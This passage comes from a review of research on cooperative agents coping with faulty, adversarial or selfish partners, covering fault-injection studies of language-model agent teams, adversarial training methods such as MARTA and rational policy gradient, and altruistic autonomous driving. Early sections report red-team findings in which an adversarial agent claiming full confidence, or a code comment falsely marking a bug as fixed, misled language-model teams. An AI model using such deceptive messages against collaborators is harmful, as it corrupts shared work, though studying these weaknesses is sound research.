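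The harm also depended on the task and the faulty agent's role. Performance fell most in code generation, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. In both systems where the researchers compared roles, a faulty agent that handed out tasks did more harm than one that carried them out. In one of these systems, the code score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

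Obvious mistakes sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. In three systems, performance improved when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. In one case, an agent asked to fix an inserted error also fixed an older one. But a code comment marking a bug as fixed could mislead all six systems into accepting the bug.

### Why another study found the opposite ranking

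In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks after a fault, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Although the faults were in the messages, a lost message looks much the same to the receiver as a teammate that has stopped working.

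The two studies use the same names for different arrangements. Zhou and colleagues' flat team is a chain with one extra link, which also sends the worker's evidence directly to the final decision-maker. Their hierarchical team has a supervisor that relies on one worker, whereas the higher-level agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams can compare several answers. In both studies, the team whose final decision-maker had a second source of information coped best.

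Zhou and colleagues' more detailed results support this explanation. Flat teams' success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the others' when the final handover of evidence failed to arrive, but less than one point higher when an earlier message went missing, because the extra link then had nothing to carry. Replacing another structure with the flat one turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, while switching to a different language model did so for at most 4.5%.

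The overall gap between 53% and 3% depends on the choice of faults, though. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the final handover, where the flat team had a backup. Some runs with the right answer also counted as failures because the required evidence was missing.

Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. That share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was still readable, and was zero when the final message didn't arrive at all. An agent that stops may therefore be easier to deal with than one that keeps sending plausible but incomplete work.

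### Position and false confidence

The position of the reliable agents can matter as much as their number. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of one strong language model and six weaker ones, which it treated as faulty. In a star-shaped network, six agents communicate only through the one at the centre. On questions about whether a request was safe to answer, the agents' final accuracy averaged 94% with the strong model at the centre and 34% with it at the edge. For maths problems, the figures were 87% and 74%. The exact numbers mean little, since each test used only ten questions, chosen because the strong model did well on them and the weak ones did badly.

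Zheng and colleagues then proposed that agents adopt answers from neighbours that report higher confidence than their own. Lee and colleagues tested this rule with four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary that always reported complete confidence. When all seven could communicate with each other, the strong models' accuracy on maths problems fell from 81% to 50%, while the weaker models' accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. On 30 common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 85% to 17% for the strong models and from 72% to 17% for the weaker ones. One adversary could mislead almost the whole team because the rule gave the most influence to the agent that reported the highest confidence, even when its answer was wrong.

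### The objective hardly varies

Almost all of these experiments fix the agents' objective at full cooperation. Li and colleagues gave every agent the same reward, as did the researchers who tested crashed agents in the button task. The language-model agents had no adjustable weight on one another's rewards, and all but the faulty ones had instructions to solve a common task. Weng and Lee's agents are the exception, but they were all selfish.

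Li and colleagues' link between cooperation and robustness comes from comparing fully cooperative teams (w = 1) that earn more with ones that earn less, so it doesn't show whether a smaller w limits the damage. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical teams with different values of w and give them the same faults.

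## Training agents to cope with faulty partners

A designer can prepare agents for faulty partners by keeping the shared reward and changing the partners they meet in training. The coach method does this by crashing agents at random. A designer can also choose the failures more deliberately, or train an agent with partners that are competent but have different habits.

### Antagonists and social empowerment

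In 2020, Phan and colleagues proposed training cooperative agents alongside antagonists, which represent failed team members and learn to lower the team's reward. The other agents learn to do well despite them, and researchers can later use the trained antagonists to test other teams. A successor called RADAR varies the number of antagonists so that agents prepare for different numbers of failures.

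Social empowerment, which van der Heiden and colleagues proposed in the same year, adds a bonus to the reward when agents' actions can influence one another. This gives an agent a reason to react to what its partner does, rather than follow a routine that works only if the partner does its part. The method does not require faulty agents during training.

### MARTA: learning when and where to cause a fault

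A fault does more damage in some places than in others. A robot that swerves at a busy crossing may cause a pile-up, while the same mistake in an empty aisle costs a few seconds. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, present a method called MARTA that learns where faults hurt most and trains the team there. It adds two learners, the Switcher and the Adversary. Each training step works as follows:

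1. The team's agents choose their actions as usual.
2. The Switcher looks at the state and picks one agent to fail, or none.
3. If it picks an agent, the Adversary replaces that agent's action, either with a random one or with one from a policy trained to do as much harm as possible.
4. The other agents carry out their own actions, and the team learns from the reward that follows.

The Adversary receives the negative of the team's reward. The Switcher does too, but it also receives a penalty c whenever it makes an agent fail, so it does best to cause a fault only where the team's expected loss is greater than c. Suppose a fault reduces the team's expected reward by 6 at the crossing and by 1 in the empty aisle. With c = 2, the Switcher causes faults only at the crossing. With c = 0, it causes them in both places, and constant faults can make a team so cautious that it gets little done. A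 designer who doesn't know what c should be can instead limit the Switcher to a fixed number of faults.

Mguni and colleagues prove that this game has a single minimax value in every state s:

v\*(s) = min_g max_π v(s | π, g) = max_π min_g v(s | π, g),

where π is the team's joint policy, g is the Switcher's policy, and the Adversary always responds as harmfully as it can. The team can guarantee itself v\*, and the Switcher can prevent it from getting more. They also prove that a form of Q-learning converges to this solution if it stores a separate value for every combination of state and actions. If it instead estimates values as weighted sums of fixed features, it still converges, but the error can be up to 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is about seven times. None of these proofs covers the neural networks in the experiments.

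The experiments cover four domains:

- Traffic Junction, where cars cross intersections without colliding
- Level-Based Foraging, where several agents may have to lift a food item together
- SimpleTag, where pursuers chase an evader
- three StarCraft II battles, with three, five and eight units

The researchers added MARTA to QMIX and to VDN, the earlier method that sums the agents' action values. The table gives the average final return in tests with faults:

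| Task | QMIX | QMIX + MARTA | VDN | VDN + MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SimpleTag | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3 units | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |

MARTA raised the average in all twelve comparisons, but each average comes from only three training runs. The largest percentage gain, 117% for VDN with three units, is one of the least certain, because the baseline of 2.57 has a standard deviation of 3.14. With eight units, the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The results for SimpleTag and for VDN in Traffic Junction are more convincing, because the gains are several times larger than that variation. The QMIX and VDN columns are not directly comparable,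 because the two methods often faced different faults.

The Switcher's choices seem to matter. In Traffic Junction, it caused faults mainly at intersections and where cars enter or leave. In SimpleTag, the team did much worse when a random trigger replaced the Switcher.

### When an adversary sabotages its own side

MARTA limits its attacks by penalising each fault. Without such a limit, an adversary can stop a cooperative agent from learning anything, because the easiest way to lower a partner's reward in a cooperative game is to wreck the shared task. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, by contrast, minimising the opponent's reward is the same as playing well, and the opponent can learn from its losses.

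Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and illustrate it with a small game. In warehouse terms, two robots have to meet in one of two aisles, but robot 2 can also block the entrance to both. They share these rewards:

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 goes right | Robot 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
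| **Robot 1 goes right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If robot 2 learns to minimise robot 1's reward, it always blocks. Robot 1 then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Lauffer and colleagues avoid this by requiring the adversary to be rational. By their definition, a policy π_i is rational if it is a best response to at least one policy π′ that the other agents could follow:

π_i ∈ BR(π′) for some π′.

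Going to the same aisle as the partner, left or right, is a best response. Blocking never is, so robot 2 can no longer block, and the worst it can do is go to the aisle robot 1 didn't choose. Robot 1's best protection is to choose each aisle half the time, which earns it an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

This definition is quite permissive because a rational adversary doesn't have to respond well to its actual partner, and the policy π′ that justifies its behaviour may be foolish. In Chicken, going straight is a best response to a driver who swerves, so a rational adversary can always go straight, as an unrestricted one would. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner's only rational action is to defect.

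Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) enforces the condition by giving the adversary a training partner called a manipulator:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, where it maximises only its own reward. It therefore learns to respond well to the manipulator.
2. The manipulator calculates how a change in its own behaviour would alter what the adversary learns over the next few steps.
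3. It then changes its behaviour so that the adversary becomes a worse partner for the agent under attack, the victim.
4. If the aim is to make the victim more robust, the victim trains with the adversary and learns to cope.

For example, the manipulator goes right during practice to make robot 2 go right. The adversary also trains a little with the victim, because otherwise the manipulator could succeed by leaving the adversary unprepared for the real game.

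### What rational adversaries found

One test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a small kitchen. A cook trained with a copy of itself earned 240 with that copy, but only 4.6 with a rational partner that RPG found. The first cook had learned to walk around the kitchen clockwise, and the new partner walked counterclockwise. Neither cook was faulty, and either direction would have worked if both had chosen it.

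RPG also improved adversarial diversity, a method that trains agents to do well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's, so as to produce a varied set of partners for later training. Without RPG, these agents scored 240 with their own partners and about 1 with others in the same kitchen. They scored so low with others because they stood in front of the plate dispenser whenever they met an unfamiliar partner, not because their styles were very different. With RPG, they scored 240 in both cases, so this kitchen apparently offers few truly incompatible ways of working.

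These agents also coped well with partners from other training runs. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass onions to the other, they scored close to the maximum with every partner tested when they were the one receiving. Ordinary agents often scored almost nothing with unfamiliar partners.

In another game, two agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward of 1 if they then present coins of the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues hid each agent's position from the other, so that agents couldn't adjust to what they saw. They then exposed trained agents to two kinds of rational attack. One minimised the victim's reward, and the other searched for a partner that a different agent could work well with but the victim could not.

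| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Minimum-reward attack | Attack through a partner others can work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| With itself | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a rational adversary that minimised its reward | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational adversary that others could work with | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The agent that had trained with itself looked robust under the first attack, probably because that attack often missed the weakness that the second attack exposed.

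RPG has not been proven to converge to rational policies. Its estimates are noisy, so it needs large batches of experience, and the diversity version took about six times as long as training an agent with itself. The experiments had only two players, so it is unclear how well the method works in larger teams.

### Worst-case utility and worst-case regret

Another approach starts with a fixed pool of training partners and changes how often the agent meets each one. Agents usually meet all partners equally often, which prepares them for an average partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) instead lets an opponent called "nature" set the frequencies. Nature favours the partners with which the agent does worst, and the agent keeps learning with the changing mixture. Ad hoc teamwork means working with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on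 a plan first.

"Worst" can mean two things. Utility is the return that the agent earns with a partner. Regret is the difference between this return and the highest one that any policy could earn with the same partner. Suppose a warehouse robot can follow a cautious or an ambitious policy, which lead to these numbers of deliveries:

| | With a broken partner | With a reliable partner | Worst-case utility | Worst-case regret |
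|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 3 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| **Ambitious** | 1 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| **Best possible** | 3 | 20 | | |

The cautious policy has the higher worst-case utility because it always makes at least three deliveries, but the ambitious policy has the lower worst-case regret because it is never more than two deliveries short of what was possible. Utility is the natural choice if falling below some minimum would be a disaster, while regret suits a designer who doesn't want a few hopeless partners to determine how the robot behaves with all the others.

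Utility has the same weakness as unrestricted adversarial training. If one partner makes success impossible, nature can choose that partner every time, and the agent learns nothing. Regret avoids this problem because an impossible task has zero regret. But calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return with each partner, which usually means training a separate agent for each one.

Villin and colleagues first tested both versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that copied the agent's last move. The agent could also meet a copy of itself. The researchers then tested it with 512 new partners whose policies were close to the originals:

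| Training | Average utility with new partners | Worst-case utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise worst-case utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| All partners equally often | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Only copies of itself | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The agent with the best worst-case utility had learned mostly to defect. A partner that always defects limits the agent to 3 over three rounds, and nature chose that partner so often that the agent hardly learned how to respond to cooperation. Its regret of 9 matches that of two copies of the agent defecting throughout, each earning 3 instead of a possible 12. In a social dilemma, an agent can therefore become robust by giving up on cooperation. The regret version avoided much of this loss, though its worst-case utility was slightly lower.

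In the cooking game, the partners varied in how much they cared about each other's rewards. In the notation used here, their w ranged from −0.2 to 1.2, so a few were slightly spiteful. The table gives average returns, with the worst case in brackets:

| Training | Training partners | New partners from a separate training run | Partners from Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise worst-case utility | 267 (225) | 196 (66) | 274 (225) |
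| Minimise worst-case regret | 232 (144) | 172 (65) | 207 (149) |
| All partners equally often | 210 (97) | 151 (34) | 172 (106) |
| Only copies of itself | 125 (16) | 117 (7) | 101 (29) |

Both minimax versions beat equal sampling, even on the average over the training partners, which equal sampling is meant to maximise. The agent trained with equal sampling therefore cannot have finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture of partners acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. The regret version may have done less well because the researchers could only estimate the best possible returns. Each result comes from three training runs.

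### An unsteady partner in the Stag Hunt

A partner can also be unreliable because it is still learning and keeps changing its policy. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects cooperation in the Stag Hunt. With one set of payoffs, a hunter earns 5 if both hunt the stag, −5 if it hunts the stag alone and 2 if it hunts hares.

If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, joining in earns 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5 on average. This is more than the 2 earned from hares only if q exceeds 0.7. If q is 0.75, the stag earns 2.5 on average, 0.5 more than hares, but each hunt brings either 5 or −5. The agent needs about 300 hunts for this gap to be twice its standard error.

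A gradient learner adjusts its policy long before that. After a run of failed hunts, it goes after the stag less often, which makes it a less reliable partner. Once each agent hunts the stag less than 70% of the time, hunting hares really is the better choice for both, and further learning leads them away from cooperation. Ganguly and colleagues describe this collapse as exponential and irreversible. In their formula, however, the probability of cooperating falls towards the threshold without crossing it, so crossing it still requires bad luck.

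Making the agent averse to risky rewards only makes matters worse. The stag is the risky choice and hares are the safe one. If the agent subtracts one standard deviation from the average return of each action, it needs q to be above 0.94 instead of 0.7 before it hunts the stag. (The paper's own formula gives 0.75, because it divides the penalty by the payoff range once too often.)

The researchers therefore leave the rewards unchanged and make the agent learn more slowly from its stag hunts when the partner is unpredictable. Their update has three steps:

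1. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts the stag, and calculates the variance σ² = p̂(1 − p̂).
2. It compares its latest reward with a baseline, which is the average of its past rewards.
3. If it hunted the stag, it multiplies the difference by a trust factor of 1/(1 + βσ²) before updating its policy. If it hunted hares, it uses the full difference.

With β = 1, the trust factor is never below 0.8, so it shrinks the update from each hunt by at most a fifth. It shrinks the updates from good and bad hunts equally, so whether it helps depends on the baseline, which is the agent's average reward. If the baseline is 4, most hunts with an unsteady partner fall short of that average, and shrinking their updates lowers the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.65. If the baseline is 2, the threshold doesn't change, and if it is 0, the threshold rises to about 0.74. The trust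 factor can therefore help a successful pair get through a run of bad hunts, but it makes recovery harder for a pair that has been doing badly.

The paper's theorem leaves out the baseline and puts the threshold at 0.68 for these payoffs, while its table of predictions lists 0.58.

The experiments don't settle whether the method works. Over 3,000 episodes with a randomly changing partner, an agent with β = 1 settled on hunting the stag, while ordinary PPO hunted it about 63% of the time. But if the partner's random choices favoured neither action, the partner hunted the stag only half the time, and the agent would have earned more from hares with the payoffs above. In another experiment, agents labelled β = 1 cooperated only about half the time when partner noise reached 40%, while agents with no risk adjustment still cooperated more than 90% of the time. The labels may refer to different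 uses of β, but this result also conflicts with the claim that ordinary learners collapse. The paper says that agents with prosocial rewards collapse too, but reports no results for them.

The "price of paranoia" is the total reward of a cooperating pair divided by that of a pair that always plays safe, which here is 10/4 = 2.5. Protecting against bad partners reduces reward when the partner turns out to be good.

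### The cost when nobody fails

How much an agent loses by training with faulty partners depends on how often the faults occur. In the climbing game, the row agent should aim for the best outcome unless its partner errs more than about 39% of the time. An agent trained with rarer faults still aims for that outcome and loses nothing, but one trained with more frequent faults learns the safe action, which earns 0 instead of 11 with a partner that never errs. A designer who sets the training fault rate too high as a precaution can therefore lose the whole benefit of cooperation.

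The two robots that have to meet in an aisle show the same trade-off. If they have agreed to go left, they earn 1 every time. A robot that chooses at random to guard against partners with other habits earns only 0.5 on average, even when its partner keeps to the agreement. An agent that could recognise its partner's habits during play would lose less, which may explain why some of the cooks did well with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

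MARTA's reported scores come from tests with faults, so they don't show how much the team loses when every agent works properly. A large hidden loss is less likely in the tests where at most one step in ten had a fault. In others, faults occurred up to 60% of the time, and a team could score well on these while being needlessly cautious in normal use.

### Faults outside the training set

Mguni and colleagues also trained teams in which a single agent failed, then tested them in settings where any agent could fail at any step. MARTA did better than EIR, an earlier method for coping with hostile teammates, in all four domains. The two methods had performed about equally well when the test faults matched the training faults. MARTA's results in Traffic Junction still differed between matching and non-matching faults, so the training did not carry over completely.

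The faults in these tests were also intermittent, like those of a robot with a loose connection. At each step, an agent had a fixed chance of taking a bad action, and it might work normally again at the next step. A team can often wait out a brief fault, but if a robot stops permanently, as with a flat battery, another has to take over its work.

RPG by design trains agents only with rational partners, which leaves out a whole class of faults. In the coin game, Lauffer and colleagues also tried an unrestricted saboteur that collected no coins, and every victim earned 0, regardless of its training. No policy can earn anything with such a partner in that game, but a warehouse robot could often work around another robot that blocks one aisle. RPG gives agents no practice at this. It is therefore better suited to preparing agents for functioning robots from another company, and MARTA to preparing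 them for breakdowns and hacked robots.

The minimax method comes with a guarantee for new partners, but only for those that resemble the training partners. Suppose every new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total, even in the state where they differ most. Then the worst-case utility falls by less than

ε × T² × R / 2,

where T is the number of steps and R is the largest possible reward per step. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, ε was 0.5 and R was 5, so the guaranteed limit on the loss is 11.25. The agent's worst-case utility in training was only 3, and no agent can earn less than 0 in this game, so the guarantee is empty. The agent did much better than that in practice, since its worst case with new partners was still 3.

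For longer tasks, the limit on the loss grows with the square of the number of steps. With 100 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, ε has to be below 0.002 to keep the loss under 10. In the cooking experiments, which are more informative, the best agent's worst case stayed at 225 with the Melting Pot partners but dropped to 66 with partners produced by the same method in a separate training run. A designer should therefore reserve some kinds of fault for testing and also run a test without faults.

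## Whether partial cooperation protects against unreliable partners

If fully cooperative agents depend on their partners, semi-cooperative agents may seem safer, because they care less about a joint result that a faulty partner can spoil. This inference has four premises:

1. A fully cooperative group loses a lot of reward when one of its members fails.
2. The agents depend on each other because of the weight they put on others' rewards.
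3. With a smaller weight, an agent chooses actions that depend less on its partner.
4. The group gains more from this caution when partners fail than it loses when they don't.

The climbing game and the crash experiments show that failures can be severe, at least where one agent's action is useless or harmful without the other's. It is much less clear that the weight w causes them, since w makes no difference in the climbing game and changing the training partners was enough to fix the button task. But the agents shared a single reward in both cases, and a smaller weight might still help if an agent can also earn some reward on its own.

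### A joint task and a private chore

Suppose robot 1 can join robot 2 in a task that pays 5 to each of them if both work on it. Or it can do a chore that earns it 3 for certain and earns robot 2 nothing. Robot 2 always goes to the joint task, but with probability p it fails, and then the task pays nobody. Robot 1 values the joint task at (1 − p)(5 + 5w) and the chore at 3, so it leaves the joint task once

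p > 1 − 3/(5 + 5w).

This threshold is 0.4 for a selfish robot, 0.6 at w = 0.5 and 0.7 at w = 1. The group earns 10(1 − p) from the joint task and 3 from the chore, so the best threshold for the group is 0.7. If robot 1 knows p, a weight below 1 can therefore only lower the group's earnings. At p = 0.5, a selfish robot does the chore, and the group earns 3 instead of the 5 it would earn from the joint task.

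A smaller weight can help if robot 1 is wrong about p. The table shows the group's expected reward:

| Robot 1 believes p is | True p | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the selfish robot does better for the group than the cooperative ones, but only by luck. It has the same wrong belief as they do, but requires a more reliable partner before it joins in. In the third row, robot 1 is certain its partner is reliable, so it joins in at any w.

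### How much caution is worth having

One case can't tell a designer whether the caution pays off overall. Suppose robot 1 meets many partners whose failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it leaves the joint task whenever the true rate is above t, the group's average reward is

5.45 − 5(t − 0.7)².

With correct beliefs, t is the threshold calculated above. If robot 1 always underestimates the failure rate by 0.1, t is 0.1 higher.

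| Robot 1's estimate of p | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.00 | 5.40 | 5.45 |
| 0.1 too low | 5.25 | 5.45 | 5.40 |
| 0.3 too low | 5.45 | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 too high | 4.65 | 5.25 | 5.40 |
| Always 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

This is about the strongest argument for semi-cooperative agents. At w = 0.5, the caution reduces the reward by less than 1% when the estimate is right, and it exactly corrects an estimate that is 0.1 too low. Agents trained with reliable partners probably underestimate failures. But if their partners never failed in training, their situation is closer to the last row, where the weight makes no difference.

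Uncertainty about p does not by itself justify a smaller weight, because the group's reward depends only on the average of the failure rates that robot 1 considers possible. Suppose its partner fails either 50% or 80% of the time. Doing the chore is better for the group only if the 80% rate has a probability above two thirds, which is exactly when the average exceeds 70%. A fully cooperative robot with the right average makes this choice without a smaller w.

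The weight is also an awkward way to set a safety margin, because the margin depends on the reward robot 1 can get alone, not on how unreliable its partner is. At w = 0.5, robot 1 leaves the joint task at a failure rate 0.1 lower than it should if the chore's reward is 3, but only 0.03 lower if the reward is 1. A designer who wants a margin of 0.1 can keep w = 1 and add 0.1 to the estimated failure rate, which works the same way for any chore.

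### When a smaller weight makes an agent less cautious

The safe option in this model, the chore, benefits robot 1. Suppose the safe option is instead to clear a backlog of parcels in robot 2's aisle, which earns robot 2 a certain 3 and robot 1 nothing. The group's best threshold is still 0.7. A fully cooperative robot switches to clearing parcels at that threshold, a robot with w = 0.5 switches only when p exceeds 0.8, and a selfish robot stays with the joint task as long as it has any chance of success. The smaller its weight, the less reliable a partner must be before robot 1 gives up on the joint task.

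A smaller w makes a robot more cautious if its fallback benefits itself, as a private chore does, but less cautious if the fallback is to cover for its partner. Many useful responses to a breakdown, such as towing the broken robot or taking over its deliveries, are of the second kind if the rewards go to someone else.

Caution can also spread from one robot to the other. Suppose both robots are selfish, and robot 1 joins in only if robot 2 is absent less than 40% of the time, whatever the reason. If robot 2 breaks down 30% of the time, robot 1 joins in. But if robot 2 also becomes cautious and does its own chore in a fifth of the shifts when it works properly, it turns up only 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time. It is then absent 44% of the time, so robot 1 leaves as well.

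### Learning the failure rate

Robot 1 could also keep w = 1 and learn how reliable its partner is. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one success and one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.5, and updates the proportion after each attempt. If the true rate is 0.8, the estimate typically passes 0.7 after about five attempts. Each attempt gives the group 1 less reward on average than the chore would, so the group loses about 5 in total while Robot 1 learns.

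A selfish robot avoids that loss because it goes straight to the chore. But if it can observe its partner only by joining in, it never finds out whether its first guess about the partner was right. If the partner actually fails only 10% of the time, the group loses 6 in every round from then on.

A robot is slow to learn that its partner has become unreliable if it gives all its experience equal weight. After 1,000 training rounds without a failure, it would need about 7,000 rounds with this bad partner before its estimated failure rate reached 0.7. A running estimate that moves one tenth of the way towards each new result adapts much faster. If the partner stops working completely, this estimate rises from 0 to above 0.7 in 12 rounds.

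### Merging into traffic that may not yield

In mixed traffic, human drivers are the unreliable partners. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) simulates a highway with four autonomous cars and 20 human-driven ones, where one car has to merge from a ramp and hits the barrier at the end if it doesn't find a gap. The autonomous cars learn by Q-learning. Their social value orientation, an angle φ, sets how they weigh their own reward against the total reward of the others. That total gives less weight to distant cars and includes a bonus for a successful merge.

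Human-driven cars failed to merge in most of the test runs when the autonomous cars were selfish, and also when they were altruistic toward each other but not toward human drivers. When they were altruistic toward both, merges failed in only 12.2% of runs. In one of these runs, an autonomous car slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, while the others sped up to make room. Despite the slowdown, both kinds of car travelled further on average than when the autonomous cars were selfish.

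Toghi and colleagues trained cars with many values of the angle φ and chose the one with the lowest combined rate of crashes and failed merges. It lay between 0° and 90°, and they conclude that neither extreme is best. This is evidence against ignoring one's own reward completely, as a car does at 90°. It doesn't show that partial cooperation (w below 1) beats full cooperation (w = 1), because full cooperation between two cars is at 45°, in the middle of the range.

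The comparison with selfish cars is also lopsided because they didn't receive the merging bonus, which was about ten times as large as the other rewards. The experiment largely shows that cars learn to help with merging if they get a reward for it.

When only one of the four autonomous cars was altruistic, merges failed in 74.4% of runs, so the altruistic cars depended heavily on each other. But the researchers designed the scenario so that no autonomous car could make room for the merging car on its own, and the experiment can't show how often this is true in real traffic.

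### More aggressive drivers

In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) tested whether altruistic cars would still do well if the human drivers were harder to deal with. They simulated conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers. Conservative drivers keep a three-second gap to the car ahead, while aggressive drivers keep a gap of half a second. Aggressive drivers also change lanes even if this forces the car behind to brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than most real cars can.

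The advantage of altruistic over selfish autonomous cars grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. If putting a smaller weight on others' rewards protected a group against difficult partners, one would expect the advantage to shrink. Conservative drivers usually leave the merging car a gap anyway, but when the drivers are aggressive, somebody else has to make room.

Part of the trend may simply reflect how dangerous the traffic was, since altruistic cars can't prevent many crashes where few happen. As before, they also needed each other's help. The table gives the share of runs with a crash:

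| Human drivers | All autonomous cars altruistic | Only one altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Conservative | 0% | 2.3% |

A group of altruistic cars can therefore compensate for unreliable outsiders as long as its own members are reliable. The experiment didn't include an altruistic car that breaks down or drives at random, which would be a much harder test of the group.

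Valiente and colleagues distinguish aggressive drivers from selfish ones, but their settings mix the two. Their lane-changing rule includes a politeness factor, which is how much a driver cares about slowing others down. It is 0 for aggressive drivers and 1 for conservative ones. When they varied lane changing separately from acceleration and following distance, altruism's advantage grew more with aggressive acceleration and following, which don't involve the politeness factor, than with aggressive lane changing. They suspect this is because the scenarios involve more speeding up and slowing down than lane changing.

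As in the crash experiments, training partners affected how well the cars performed. All the cars were altruistic, but those trained among conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. The researchers believe these cars had learned to rely on human drivers to yield. Cars trained among moderate drivers or a mixture coped better.

Some of the protection came from a safety filter rather than from the weight or the training partners. The filter estimated the time to a collision and replaced actions that would soon cause one. With aggressive drivers, the new system crashed in 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.1% for a similar earlier system without the filter.

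All the human drivers in these experiments were simulated. Toghi and colleagues warn that models of human drivers may be wrong about traffic with autonomous cars, because people drive differently around them, yet their own simulated drivers follow two standard formulas for ordinary traffic. Because these formulas never change, the simulated drivers can't learn that autonomous cars always make room and start cutting in front of them, as real drivers might.

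### Who benefits from considerate drivers

Buckman and colleagues simulated ordinary highway driving, where no car has to merge, using 24 cars with different preferred speeds. They made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the drivers prosocial, with an angle of 45°, and the rest egoistic. They ran each mix from ten starting arrangements and compared every car's average speed with its speed when all drivers were egoistic.

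The share of prosocial drivers had no statistically significant effect on overall speed. There may have been a slight loss when few drivers were prosocial, a slight gain when more were, and a slight loss when all were. Buckman and colleagues suggest that the losses from changing lanes and slowing down for others roughly cancelled out the gains, and that when every driver is prosocial, nobody is left to take advantage of the help. At twice the traffic density, cooperation lowered speeds, perhaps because there was no room to let anyone pass.

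Egoistic drivers got faster as more of the others became prosocial, while prosocial drivers' speeds hardly changed. This suggests that the benefits of semi-cooperative driving can go mainly to drivers who don't cooperate. The study provides little evidence about faults, because every driver planned its moves rationally and knew how much the others cared about each other.

### Varying the weight and the faults together

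None of these three driving studies varies both the weight on others and the rate of faults. Valiente and colleagues come closest, testing two weights and several levels of aggressiveness, but an aggressive driver still follows its usual rule. The tests of the coach, the 13 disturbances and MARTA varied the faults, but the agents in each team shared a reward. The Cleanup experiments with credos varied the weights but included no faulty agents.

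The joint-task model suggests that a test should vary more than w and the fault rate. It should include tasks where the fallback benefits the agent itself and tasks where it benefits others, because the effect of w may reverse between them. It should also compare agents trained with faults to agents trained without them. Otherwise, a smaller w could look useless only because every agent acted as if its partners would never fail.

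### Exploitation by a selfish partner

A partner that works perfectly may still be unreliable because it has different goals. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish partner always defects. If protection means keeping the agent's own reward from falling to 0, a small weight is enough. An agent with w below 1/4 also defects and earns 1, but the two agents then earn 2 in total, instead of the 5 they would earn if the agent cooperated.

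If the agent's weight on others, w, is above 1/4, the agent cooperates with a defector, so a selfish partner that learns over many rounds finds that defecting earns it 5 per round. Cooperating would earn the partner only 3 if w is above 2/3, and 0 if w is between 1/4 and 2/3, because the agent would then defect. No fixed weight on others gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate in this game. To create one, the agent has to make its behaviour depend on what the partner does.

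### Conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation is the main alternative to a fixed weight. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, which Axelrod's tournaments made famous. A player begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move.

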